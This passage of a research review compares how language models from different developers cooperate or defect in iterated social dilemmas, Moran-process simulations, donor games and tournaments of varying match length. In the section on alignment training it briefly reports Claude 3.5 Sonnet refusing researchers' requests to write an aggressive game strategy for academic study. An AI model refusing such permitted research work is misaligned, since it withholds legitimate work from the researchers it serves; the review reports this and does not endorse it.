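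The study covered two games besides the public goods game. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to avoid a loss, and in the common pool game, players draw on a shared stock that regrows. The table gives the average cooperation rate over all histories, with group-minded programs first and selfish ones second.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
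|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

Gemini's group-minded programs cooperated least in all three games. In the public goods game, they came closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three opponents cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's came closer to one that requires only one opponent to have cooperated.

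Gemini was not consistently the least cooperative of the three models, since its selfish programs were the most cooperative in the public goods game. Its programs changed less than Claude's or GPT's when the instruction changed from group-minded to selfish. Willis and colleagues measured the gap between each model's group-minded and selfish programs relative to the usual spread within each set. In the public goods game, the gap was 2.0 times the spread for Claude, 1.8 for GPT and 0.9 for Gemini. Gemini's gap was also the smallest in the other two games.

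Each instruction used one of eight words, such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". Seven of the words produced programs that resembled the others in their group, selfish or group-minded. But in the common pool game, all three models responded to "collective" with programs closer to the selfish set than to the other group-minded ones. The differences between developers' models are thus in addition to those that a single word can cause.

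### Developer, model or method

Payne and Alloui-Cros described Google's models as ruthless and OpenAI's as trusting, and OpenAI's entrant cooperated more than Google's in all seven of their tournaments. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested the two newer models from those tournaments, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in ten games where individual and group interests conflict, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o mini again cooperated more, in 50.3% of moves compared with 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

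OpenAI's models had cooperated more than Google's, but the next generation reversed this pattern. GPT-5 Mini cooperated in 6.3% of moves and Gemini 3 Flash in 56.8%. Among the small models that all played each other, OpenAI's cooperation fell from GPT-4o mini through GPT-4.1 Mini (38.5%) to GPT-5 Nano (1.5%), while Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cooperativeness of a developer's models in 2025 was therefore a poor guide to how its next small model would behave.

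The paper concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. But the developer is a weak guide to any particular model, because cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's.

Anthropic's models were more alike. The four strongest cooperated in 69.0% to 71.5% of moves, and the two small Haiku models in 39% to 40%. Part of this gap may come from their opponents. The strong models faced only fixed strategies, whereas the Haiku models also played other language models, some of which defected almost every time.

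The study found a similar pattern in the vocabulary of 41,520 explanations that models wrote for their moves. It gave each model a score between −1 and 1, which is positive if the model's explanations resemble those of its developer's other models more than those of any other developer's models. Anthropic's models scored between 0.20 and 0.62, while the OpenAI models in the comparison scored between −0.68 and −0.54. With Anthropic's models excluded, explanations from the same developer's models were no more alike than explanations from different developers' models. Because the method counts words, it may have picked up the Anthropic models' habit of mentioning fairness and mutual benefit, which need not correspond to a strategy.

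The study also reports a simpler fingerprint with two numbers, which ignores the player's own previous move:

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |

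The paper classifies Claude Opus 4.6 as a strict reciprocator and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, because they forgive even less often. The distinction is weak, because the paper counts GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator even though it forgives less often (1.5%) than Gemini 3 Pro (2.8%), a grudge-holder, and because the strongest models played each opponent only once per game.

The results for Llama 3.3 are the clearest sign that the method matters. The model cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, which the paper calls anti-reciprocal. Yet when Pal and colleagues asked the same model directly, it cooperated every time after mutual cooperation and only 26% of the time after being exploited, much like generous tit-for-tat. The two-number fingerprint pools ten games, including one about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, where doing the opposite of the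 others can be sensible. This may explain part of the contradiction, and differences in prompts and opponents may explain the rest.

Models from the same developer can also differ in the programs they write. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive programs were far more cooperative than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Zúñiga Bolívar found that in the Moran process from a balanced start, the aggressive disposition took over in 14% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro but in only 2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini also rounded to 2%.

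Even so, an individual model's behaviour is partly predictable. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found marked differences in forgiveness and exploitation. From a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 scenarios, their method predicted its behaviour in new ones, accounting for about half of the variation (70% at best). An instruction to be rational pushed some model families in opposite directions, so a fingerprint measured without an instruction may not show how a model will respond to one.

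### One converter for four laboratories

Zúñiga Bolívar's comparison of Western models could not separate a model's strategy from its coding skill, because each model converted its own prose strategies into code. In *Not a Monolith*, his study of four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1), he removed this confound by having each model write its own strategies and GPT-5.4 Mini convert them all.

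Otherwise the experiment followed the design of his Western study. These results are for the Default style from a balanced start. Each total is the sum of an agent's average payoffs per round against its 11 initial opponents.

| Model | Aggressive programs' cooperation with cooperative ones | Aggressive agent's total | Cooperative agent's total | Runs that ended all-aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
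| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 11.0 | 25.0 | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29% | 18.3 | 28.5 | 2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 20.1 | 28.1 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 20.9 | 27.6 | 9% |

Aggressive programs ended far below the neutral baseline of 33%, whichever of the four models wrote them. Four of the six pairs of models differed significantly after correction for six comparisons. The other two pairs were Qwen and Kimi, which both had low rates, and GLM and DeepSeek, which both had higher ones.

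The models with the higher rates did not write the most hostile programs. Qwen's aggressive programs defected in every round. Against a cooperative program, they gained 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the remaining 999, an average of 1.004 points per round. The other three models' aggressive programs sometimes cooperated, earned more from cooperative opponents and survived better. Ranking the models by aggressive total gives the same order as ranking them by all-aggressive outcomes.

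Qwen's result also rests on very little variety. Within each disposition, all 25 of its Default programs cooperated about equally often.

Zúñiga Bolívar tentatively groups Qwen and Kimi as resistant to aggressive takeover and GLM and DeepSeek as prone to it. The grouping fits the Default prompt style well. When runs in that style started with eight aggressive agents, those agents took over in 17% of runs for Kimi, 19% for Qwen, 37% for DeepSeek and 45% for GLM. But in the Prose style, the rate was 57% for Kimi and 48% for DeepSeek. From a balanced start in that style, Kimi's runs also ended all-aggressive more often than DeepSeek's (18% against 13%). Only GLM was at or near the highest takeover rate in every style, so prompt style probably matters as much as the developer here.

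Using the same converter for every model can still distort their strategies. To check, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 reconvert a random 8 of the 75 programs in each set and reran the Moran process from a balanced start. The share of all-aggressive outcomes changed by at most 4 percentage points. The largest change was in DeepSeek's own Default set, from 9% to 13%. He concludes that the differences between laboratories don't depend on the converter.

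The check is too small to fully support that. About nine tenths of the programs stayed the same, so the results could hardly have changed much. If replacing a tenth of a set can shift an outcome by 4 points, replacing the whole set might shift it more, although some of that shift may be chance.

In 5 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, the partial conversion changed which disposition took over most often. Each change was between the cooperative and neutral dispositions, which often play almost identically. The cooperative disposition took over most often in 6 of the 12 combinations with the first converter and in 9 after the partial conversion.

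Zúñiga Bolívar compares these counts with 9 of 12 for his Western models and finds no significant difference. The 9 comes from the first version of his Western study, in which two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets were incomplete, with 21 and 7 programs instead of 75. After he generated them in full, the count rose to 10 of 12. Repeating his test with 10 lowers the p-value, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance, from 0.21 to about 0.08, which is still above the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the second converter's 9 of 12 no longer matches the Western figure exactly.

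The comparison of all-aggressive outcomes does not use that count. In the Default style from a balanced start, these outcomes averaged 5% for both the four Chinese and the four Western models, but individual Chinese models ranged from 1% to 9% and Western ones from 2% to 14%. This suggests that the choice of model matters more than its country of origin. However, the Western programs still come from four different converters, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves rerunning them with GPT-5.4 Mini as the only converter to future work.

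## Which dispositions spread from a balanced start

A fingerprint describes how a model plays, but whether that way of playing spreads depends on how it scores against the other agents in the population. Willis and colleagues tested this with a Moran process. In their simplest test, the population starts with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents, and no agent makes mistaken moves. If scores made no difference, each disposition would take over in 33% of runs.

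### How often each disposition took over

Ten models have been tested this way, each with the three prompt styles. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 100 runs per setting, and the eight newer models, from Zúñiga Bolívar's Western and Chinese studies, had 500 runs per setting. Each cell gives the percentages of runs that ended all-aggressive, all-cooperative and all-neutral, in that order.

| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
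|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 53 / 33 | 19 / 48 / 33 | 13 / 38 / 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 / 49 / 47 | 16 / 51 / 33 | 14 / 42 / 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 49 / 49 | 23 / 39 / 38 | 5 / 48 / 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 49 / 48 | 21 / 47 / 32 | 24 / 47 / 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 42 / 45 | 27 / 40 / 33 | 19 / 43 / 38 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 53 / 45 | 4 / 70 / 26 | 12 / 45 / 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 47 / 44 | 16 / 39 / 45 | 13 / 41 / 46 |
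| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 46 / 53 | 12 / 44 / 44 | 14 / 44 / 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 49 / 49 | 13 / 48 / 38 | 18 / 42 / 40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 23 / 46 / 32 | 21 / 37 / 42 |

The aggressive disposition finished below its 33% baseline in all 30 combinations of model and style. Its best result, 27% with Gemini 3.1 Pro's Refine programs, was about three standard errors below the baseline. The cooperative disposition took over more often than any other in 4 of the 6 combinations that Willis and colleagues ran, 10 of the 12 in the Western study and 6 of the 12 in the Chinese one.

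These are results for two-player matches. In groups of up to 64 players, Willis and colleagues later found that selfish setups came to dominate.

### Why aggressive agents lose ground

The payoffs in the GPT-4o Default tournament show how this happens. Each column gives what one kind of agent earns per round against the opponent in each row.

| Opponent | Aggressive agent earns | Cooperative agent earns | Neutral agent earns |
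|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

An aggressive agent outscores every cooperative or neutral opponent it meets, but it falls behind in the population because its total score is lower. At the start, it plays three other aggressive agents, four cooperative ones and four neutral ones, and scores 3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.8 points per round of play. A cooperative agent scores 4 × 1.55 + 3 × 3.00 + 4 × 2.99 = 27.2, and a neutral one scores 27.1.

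The four aggressive agents together hold 91 of the population's 308 points, so the simulation copies one of them 29.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% if all agents had equal scores. It removes an agent at random, so in the first step the aggressive side has a 19.7% chance of gaining an agent and a 23.5% chance of losing one. A similarly small difference applies at most later steps.

The chance of takeover follows from the payoffs if cooperative and neutral agents count as one type, which is reasonable when they earn almost the same. Let g₁ be a non-aggressive agent's total divided by an aggressive agent's total when the population contains one aggressive agent, g₂ the same ratio when it contains two, and so on. From four aggressive agents out of 12, the chance that they take over is

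(1 + g₁ + g₁g₂ + g₁g₂g₃) ÷ (1 + g₁ + g₁g₂ + … + g₁g₂⋯g₁₁)

For GPT-4o's payoffs, this comes to 6.05 ÷ 28.95, or 21%. The simulation gave 14%, which is lower but within what 100 runs can produce by chance. The same calculation gives 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1% for Qwen3-Max, compared with simulated figures of 4% and 1%. Average payoffs therefore account for most of the differences between models in the Default style.

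With GPT-4o's programs, the ratio g falls from 1.31 with one aggressive agent to 1.19 with four, 1.00 with eight and 0.84 with eleven, so aggression stops being a handicap at eight. Aggressive agents do relatively better as they become common because they earn 1.81 from each other, while other agents earn 1.55 from them. When the population starts with four aggressive agents, they usually die out before reaching eight. A population that starts with eight is already at the point where aggression is no longer a handicap.

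### What "cooperative" means when neutral programs play the same way

The cooperative programs win because they retaliate. Models asked for a cooperative strategy mostly wrote a reciprocal one. Against aggressive programs, GPT-4o's cooperative programs cooperated in only 37% of rounds, and Qwen3-Max's in 0.1%. If they had cooperated in every round and the aggressive programs had always defected, an aggressive agent at the balanced start would have totaled 3 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 43 points and every other agent 7 × 3 = 21, and aggression would have spread quickly.

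They mostly did the same when asked for a neutral strategy, which makes the count of cooperative wins hard to interpret. With 500 runs, the cooperative and neutral shares have to differ by eight or nine percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Default programs fell 4 runs out of 500 short of counting as a cooperative win, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's qualified by about one percentage point.

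Only three of the 10 cooperative wins in the Western study are clear: GPT-5.4 Mini in the Refine style and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Refine and Prose styles. In these three combinations, the neutral programs behaved differently from the cooperative ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's refined cooperative programs earned 2.85 points per round from each other but only 2.31 from neutral programs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 3.00 and 2.64 in the Refine style and 2.57 and 2.09 in the Prose style. In the other nine Western combinations, the difference was below 0.17. The clearest cooperative leads in the Chinese study, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 in the Refine style, also came from the two combinations with the largest difference.

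The count of ten out of 12 is mostly near-ties, so it is not firm evidence that models favour cooperation over neutrality. The Chinese count is also mostly near-ties, and it changed when Zúñiga Bolívar reconverted a few of the programs.

The comparison with aggression doesn't have this problem. Cooperative and neutral agents make up two thirds of the starting population, so by chance they would take over in 67% of runs. They did so in 73% to 99%. So the results still show that strategies which start by cooperating and punish defection beat the aggressive strategies that the same model writes.

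### The index of differential capabilities

Zúñiga Bolívar summarises the payoffs with the index of differential capabilities, which is an aggressive agent's average payoff against the three dispositions divided by a cooperative agent's average against the same three. An index below 1 means the cooperative agent earns more. For GPT-4o's Default programs, the averages are 2.05 and 2.51, so the index is 0.82. The table also applies his formula to the two older models.

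| Model | Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
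| GLM-5.1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The index predicts the Moran results well. In the Default style, populations ended all-aggressive in 1% or 2% of runs for the three models with an index near or below 0.5, and in 14% of runs for the two models above 0.8.

For all ten models, the index was higher than in the Default style when the model used the Refine style, in which it lists its strategy's weaknesses and then rewrites it. The share of all-aggressive runs was also higher. The obvious weakness of an aggressive strategy in a 1,000-round match is that the opponent retaliates and both sides end up defecting, and the obvious fix is to cooperate more. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive programs played one another, they earned 1.00 in the Default style, the score for constant mutual defection, and 2.43 after refinement. The gap between how often its cooperative and aggressive programs cooperated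 shrank from 56 percentage points to 16.

Willis and colleagues call this narrowing potentially dangerous because it makes aggressive strategies more viable. Programs labelled aggressive do become more viable, but the refined ones are also less aggressive and earn more against one another. If every run ended with the payoff that the winning disposition earns against its own kind, GPT-4o's runs would average 2.83 points per round in both the Default and Refine styles, even though the share of runs that end all-aggressive rose from 14% to 19%.

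Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from 2.93 to 2.58 by the same calculation, but about two thirds of the loss came from its cooperative and neutral programs. Its neutral programs earned 2.50 from each other after refinement, down from 2.98. Willis and colleagues write that refinement improved aggressive strategies without much effect on the others, which fits the results for GPT-4o but not for Claude.

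The index rises both when aggressive programs improve and when cooperative ones get worse. The highest value, 0.93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's Refine programs, comes mostly from the cooperative programs getting worse. The aggressive programs' average payoff rose only from 2.26 to 2.33, while the cooperative programs' payoff from one another fell from 3.00 to 2.69. Zúñiga Bolívar takes the high values for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a sign that more capable models may use self-criticism more effectively, but Gemini's payoffs give little support to this.

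GPT-5.4 Mini is the main exception. Refinement raised its index only from 0.45 to 0.58, and its aggressive programs still earned at most 1.43 points per round against any kind of opponent. Its all-aggressive share rose from 2% to 4%, which could be chance. The Prose style, in which the model first plans for a real-world situation, raised the index to 0.82. Prose also narrowed the gap more than refinement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K2.5, so self-criticism isn't the only way to make a model's "aggressive" strategies less hostile.

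### Passing strategies on in the donor game

In the Moran process, a disposition can only spread or die out. Vallinder and Hughes had already tried something closer to cultural change in December 2024, when they let newcomers write their own strategies after reading the survivors'. In their game, the donor game, no two agents in a generation meet twice, so they can't repay each other directly. A donor decides how much to give after seeing what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what that earlier partner had given before, and so on up to three steps back. Cooperation then depends on indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those with a reputation for helping others.

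Every agent started with 10 units. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, so the agents' average holdings after 12 rounds measure how much they cooperated. The maximum average is 30,720 units, reached if everyone always gave everything. All the agents in a run used the same model, and each model had five runs.

Average holdings rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o in all five runs. The strategies changed accordingly. A randomly picked GPT-4o agent from the first generation planned to give 20% in the opening round, and one from the tenth planned to give 6%. The corresponding Claude agents planned to give 40% and 62%, and the later one's strategy also set out how to weigh three earlier donations and how to punish a stingy recipient.

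Even Claude's societies succeeded in only three of five runs. First-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold of initial generosity below which a society ends in mutual defection. This is plausible, but with five runs there is a one in ten chance that the three successes would have the three most generous starts even if initial generosity had no effect.

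Selection seems to have favoured generosity more with Claude than with GPT-4o. It favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Drift in how newcomers rewrote the advice probably also contributed.

The main result held under some changes to the rules. Tripling the donation, or multiplying it by 1.5, did not change any of the three trends. Limiting the donor's information to a single step weakened Claude's rise, which suggests that its agents used the records of their partners' partners.

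When agents could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs, Claude's holdings rose further. Gemini's fell sharply because its agents punished in 14% of encounters. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, so any benefit came from the threat of punishment or from a lucky set of starting strategies.

Later researchers have tested reputation with newer models, but they have not repeated the original experiment. Tewolde and colleagues measured payoffs on a scale from 0, when everybody defects, to 1, when everybody cooperates. Their six models scored 0.07 in single rounds with no support for cooperation, 0.32 when players could see a new partner's past moves, and 0.23 when they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The extra information went with less cooperation, the opposite of what Vallinder and Hughes found for Claude.

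In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised two objections to Vallinder and Hughes's earlier design. First, it gave agents reliable records of what others had done, which a decentralised system might lack. Second, it ended the game after a fixed number of rounds, so self-interested players should never give. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because the agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

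Zhu and colleagues ran a donation game with no known end on eight models. When agents knew only their own encounters, six of the models never donated, while GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. When recipients could post public comments about donors, donation rates rose to between 60% and 100%. The experiment shows that current models can use information about reputation, but it had no generations, so it doesn't show whether donating would spread.

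### Alignment training or tit-for-tat in the training data

Willis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning explains the models' lean towards cooperation, and Zúñiga Bolívar proposes how. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and Anthropic also trains Claude against a written set of principles. He believes both methods penalise anything resembling defection. He concedes that models might instead have learned to cooperate from similar texts about game theory, which are full of tit-for-tat, roughly the strategy that the cooperative and neutral programs play. A capable model could also arrive at reciprocity by calculation.

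Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused requests from Willis and colleagues for an aggressive strategy about academic research. These refusals are the best evidence that alignment training explains the models' cooperation, since neither memory nor calculation would make a model refuse. But a general preference for cooperation should also appear where tit-for-tat is no use, and the evidence there is weaker. GPT-4o's reciprocal programs usually beat its aggressive ones, yet its agents gave steadily less in the donor game, where they never meet the same opponent twice and so cannot copy that opponent's last move.

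Results from single-round games are similar. Five of the six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected almost every time when they played only once. The sixth, GPT-4o, was the oldest and cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. Almost none of the models' written reasons mentioned trust or the common good.

The population started with equal shares of the six models. In single-round games, selection drove GPT-4o out of the population and lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02. When the same two players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, selection raised the average payoff from 0.59 to 0.99.

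This fits models that cooperate when it earns them more points better than models that simply prefer to cooperate. The evidence is not conclusive, because Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, and that instruction could override a trained preference. The Moran studies can't distinguish these explanations either, because they include only finished models. Giving the same prompts to one model before and after its alignment training would be a more direct test.

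## How likely the match is to end

The reciprocal programs that beat aggressive ones in the Moran process played matches of 1,000 rounds, so a player who defected at the start could lose hundreds of rounds of mutual cooperation. Retaliation has less time to work in a short match. Many tournaments give each match a fixed chance of ending after each round, and the average length is 1 divided by this termination probability. Payne and Alloui-Cros used termination probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%, which give average lengths of 10, 4 and 1.33 rounds.

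### When cooperation can last

Let δ be the chance of another round, so that a termination probability of 25% means δ = 0.75. A player who always cooperates with grim trigger expects to score

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

A player who defects from the start gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

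Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit because it forgives. A player can defect once, cooperate in the next round while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then carry on as before. Those two rounds are worth 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3δ, so cooperating is at least as good only when δ is at least 2/3. The same reasoning gives a limit for the other forgiving strategies:

| Strategy | Best way to exploit it | Highest termination probability at which exploiting it doesn't pay |
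|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Defect every round | 50% |
| Tit-for-tat | Defect and cooperate in turn | 33% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Defect and cooperate in turn | 26% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Defect every round | 0% |
| Forgiver | Defect every round | 0% |

Win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver both return to cooperation after a round of mutual defection, so a player who always defects against them scores 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3 per round, the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first, and any chance that the match ends makes earlier rounds worth more than later ones. If the match has a 25% chance of ending after each round, always defecting against either of them earns an average of 13.1 points per match, while cooperating earns 12.

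Steady cooperation is therefore possible between self-interested players when the chance of the match ending after each round is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. Defecting then gains 2 points at once, and the match lasts only another third of a round on average, which is too short for punishment to cancel the gain. No other strategy can sustain cooperation either, because grim trigger already punishes a defection as harshly as the game allows.

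### How many reciprocators it takes

Mutual defection is stable at every termination probability, so reciprocators also need enough partners to begin with. Suppose a share p of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and matches last L rounds on average. Each player's expected score in a match is:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3L | L − 1 |
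| Always defect | L + 4 | L |

Tit-for-tat loses 1 point to each defector, compared with what another defector would have scored, and gains 2L − 4 points from each fellow reciprocator. It comes out ahead when p × (2L − 4) is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 ÷ (2L − 3)

In a population of tit-for-tat players and constant defectors, tit-for-tat needs a share of 1/17, about 6%, to match the defectors' score when matches average 10 rounds. The required share rises to 1/5, or 20%, at four rounds and to 100% at two rounds, where the termination probability is 50%. At 1.33 rounds no share is enough, because a defector scores 5.33 against tit-for-tat and another tit-for-tat player scores only 4.

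The requirement is stricter in a small population because an agent doesn't play itself. The table below gives the number needed among 24 agents. Its last column gives the chance of takeover, calculated with the Moran process formula, for four agents that always defect and eight that play tit-for-tat. The neutral baseline is 33%.

| Match length | Tit-for-tat share needed | Agents needed out of 24 | Chance that always defect takes over |
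|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds | 0.05% | 2 | 1% |
| 10 rounds (10% termination) | 6% | 3 | 4% |
| 4 rounds (25% termination) | 20% | 7 | 18% |
| 1.33 rounds (75% termination) | No share is enough | No number is enough | 85% |

As matches get shorter, the defectors thus go from almost certain to lose to likely to win, even though the two strategies and their payoffs stay the same.

### The tournament with a 75% termination probability

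Payne and Alloui-Cros ran one tournament under the harshest of these conditions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini as the language models. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 95.7%. The number of agents of each kind changed as follows:

| Phase | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Suspicious tit-for-tat | GPT-4o mini | Tit-for-tat | Random | Other seven strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
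| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both survivors open with a defection (Gemini almost always), and the opening move is nearly all that matters when three matches in four last a single round. The random player opens with a defection half the time and outlasted both tit-for-tat and GPT-4o mini.

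Gemini nevertheless averaged 2.21 points per round to GPT-4o mini's 2.17, a difference of under 2%. Payne and Alloui-Cros rightly point out that Gemini only had to beat the population's average in each phase, which it did and GPT-4o mini didn't. The two averages also cover different phases. GPT-4o mini played only in phases 1 and 2, when there were still plenty of cooperators to earn points from. Gemini's average includes phases 4 and 5, when it faced only its own copies and suspicious tit-for-tat and scored 1 point in nearly every round.

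By a rough calculation from the players' rules, Gemini would have earned about 3.6 points per round in phase 1, 3.0 in phase 2, 2.1 in phase 3 and 1 in each of the last two phases, an average of 2.1. GPT-4o mini would have earned about 2.3 in phase 1 and 2.0 in phase 2, an average of just under 2.2. Both averages are close to the published figures. So Gemini probably scored about 50% more than GPT-4o mini in the phases when both were in the same population.

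This works only if the published averages weight phases equally, which they almost certainly do. Gemini made about 70% of its moves in the last two phases, so an average over all its moves could reach 2.21 only if it scored the maximum of 5 in practically every earlier round. The ranking by average score has the same defect. Gemini placed fourth, although only one other strategy survived, so at least two of the three strategies ranked above it had died out.

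GPT-4o mini also died out more abruptly than its score warranted. Under the squared-score formula, a strategy with two copies loses both at once only if it scores less than half the average. GPT-4o mini scored well above that, so the step that trims the population back to 24 must have removed at least one of its copies.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also describe GPT-4o mini as becoming a nearly pure cooperator in this run, since its cooperation rate was 87.1% at a termination probability of 25%. The rise needn't mean any change in how it plays, because a model that opens with cooperation and usually retaliates will have a higher cooperation rate in shorter matches. About three quarters of all rounds in this tournament were first rounds, when there is no earlier defection to retaliate against, and GPT-4o mini always opened by cooperating. It defected five times in the whole tournament, each time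 after an opponent had exploited it.

Its real failure was that it didn't start defecting. In one explanation, it noted the 75% chance that the match would end but cooperated anyway because this "could foster trust". Gemini evidently took the probability into account, except in the one explanation where it misjudged the match's length.

### Is 25% a balance point?

At a termination probability of 25%, the tournament with the newer models ended with the same population it started with. In the tournament with the older models, the only change in five phases was that Prober lost a copy and tit-for-tat gained one. According to the paper's discussion, OpenAI's older model declined in that run, but the population table lists two copies of it in every phase. Populations changed more at 10% and far more at 75%, so Payne and Alloui-Cros describe stability as U-shaped, greatest at 25%, where they think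 the strategies balance.

The strategies did not earn about the same, as they would have if they were in balance. The population with the newer models never changed, so its five phases are comparable and the average scores can be compared directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash came fourth with 2.72 points per round, and GPT-4o mini came eighth with 2.66. If the rule had kept fractions of copies instead of rounding them, that gap alone would have made Gemini about 20% more numerous than GPT-4o mini after four updates.

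The random player is a better test, since it should die out. If the language models and the Bayesian player are treated as ordinary reciprocators, it should earn about 2.3 points per round in this field, against an average of about 2.6 for all strategies. That is roughly 12% below average, just short of the 13% at which it would lose a copy. Without rounding, a strategy that stayed 12% below average would shrink from two copies to less than one copy over four updates. The rounding is enough to explain why the number of copies of each strategy didn't change.

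The run with the older models supports the same conclusion. Its population was identical in phases 1, 2 and 3 and changed only after phase 3. Since the opponents were the same each time, luck in the matches must have pushed a score across a rounding threshold.

There is no theoretical reason to single out 25% either. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for a four-round match earns 12 points and always defecting earns 8. The two strategies break even at a termination probability of 50%, which nobody ran. Scores at 25% were still closer together than at 75%, where some were far enough apart to double a strategy's copies in one update. But each condition was run only once, which is not enough to establish a "sweet spot". Repeating the 25% tournament with an update rule that keeps fractions would settle most of the question.

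### Matches of fixed length

Both Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar fixed the length of their matches in advance. In theory, cooperation should break down when players know which round is last, so it matters whether the models knew the length when they wrote their programs. Neither paper gives the wording of its prompts. Willis and colleagues say only that the model receives information about the game, and refer readers to their code repository for the rest.

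Disclosure probably made little difference to the scores. A defection in the last round changes a total of 3,000 points by 2. The cooperative programs cooperated with each other in 99% or 100% of rounds in most sets, so cooperation hadn't unravelled from the end.

Match length itself probably made a large difference. Qwen3-Max's programs played almost exactly like the always-defect and tit-for-tat agents in the Moran calculation above, and the 1% given there for 1,000-round matches agrees with the simulation. In four-round matches its aggressive programs would have won about 18% of the time, and with a termination probability of 75% they would usually have won. A model that knew its matches would be short might write different programs. Still, the matches in which aggressive programs did poorly in these studies were very long.

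Pal and colleagues tested the effect of telling models how long a match would last. In their ten-round matches, every model cooperated throughout if the prompt left the end open. When the prompt specified exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 changed its play, defecting only in the last round of every game. The other four models passed up a gain, since defecting in a known last round scores more whatever the opponent does. GPT-5 didn't extend this logic to the ninth round, when it could have defected too because it could expect its opponent to defect in the tenth anyway.

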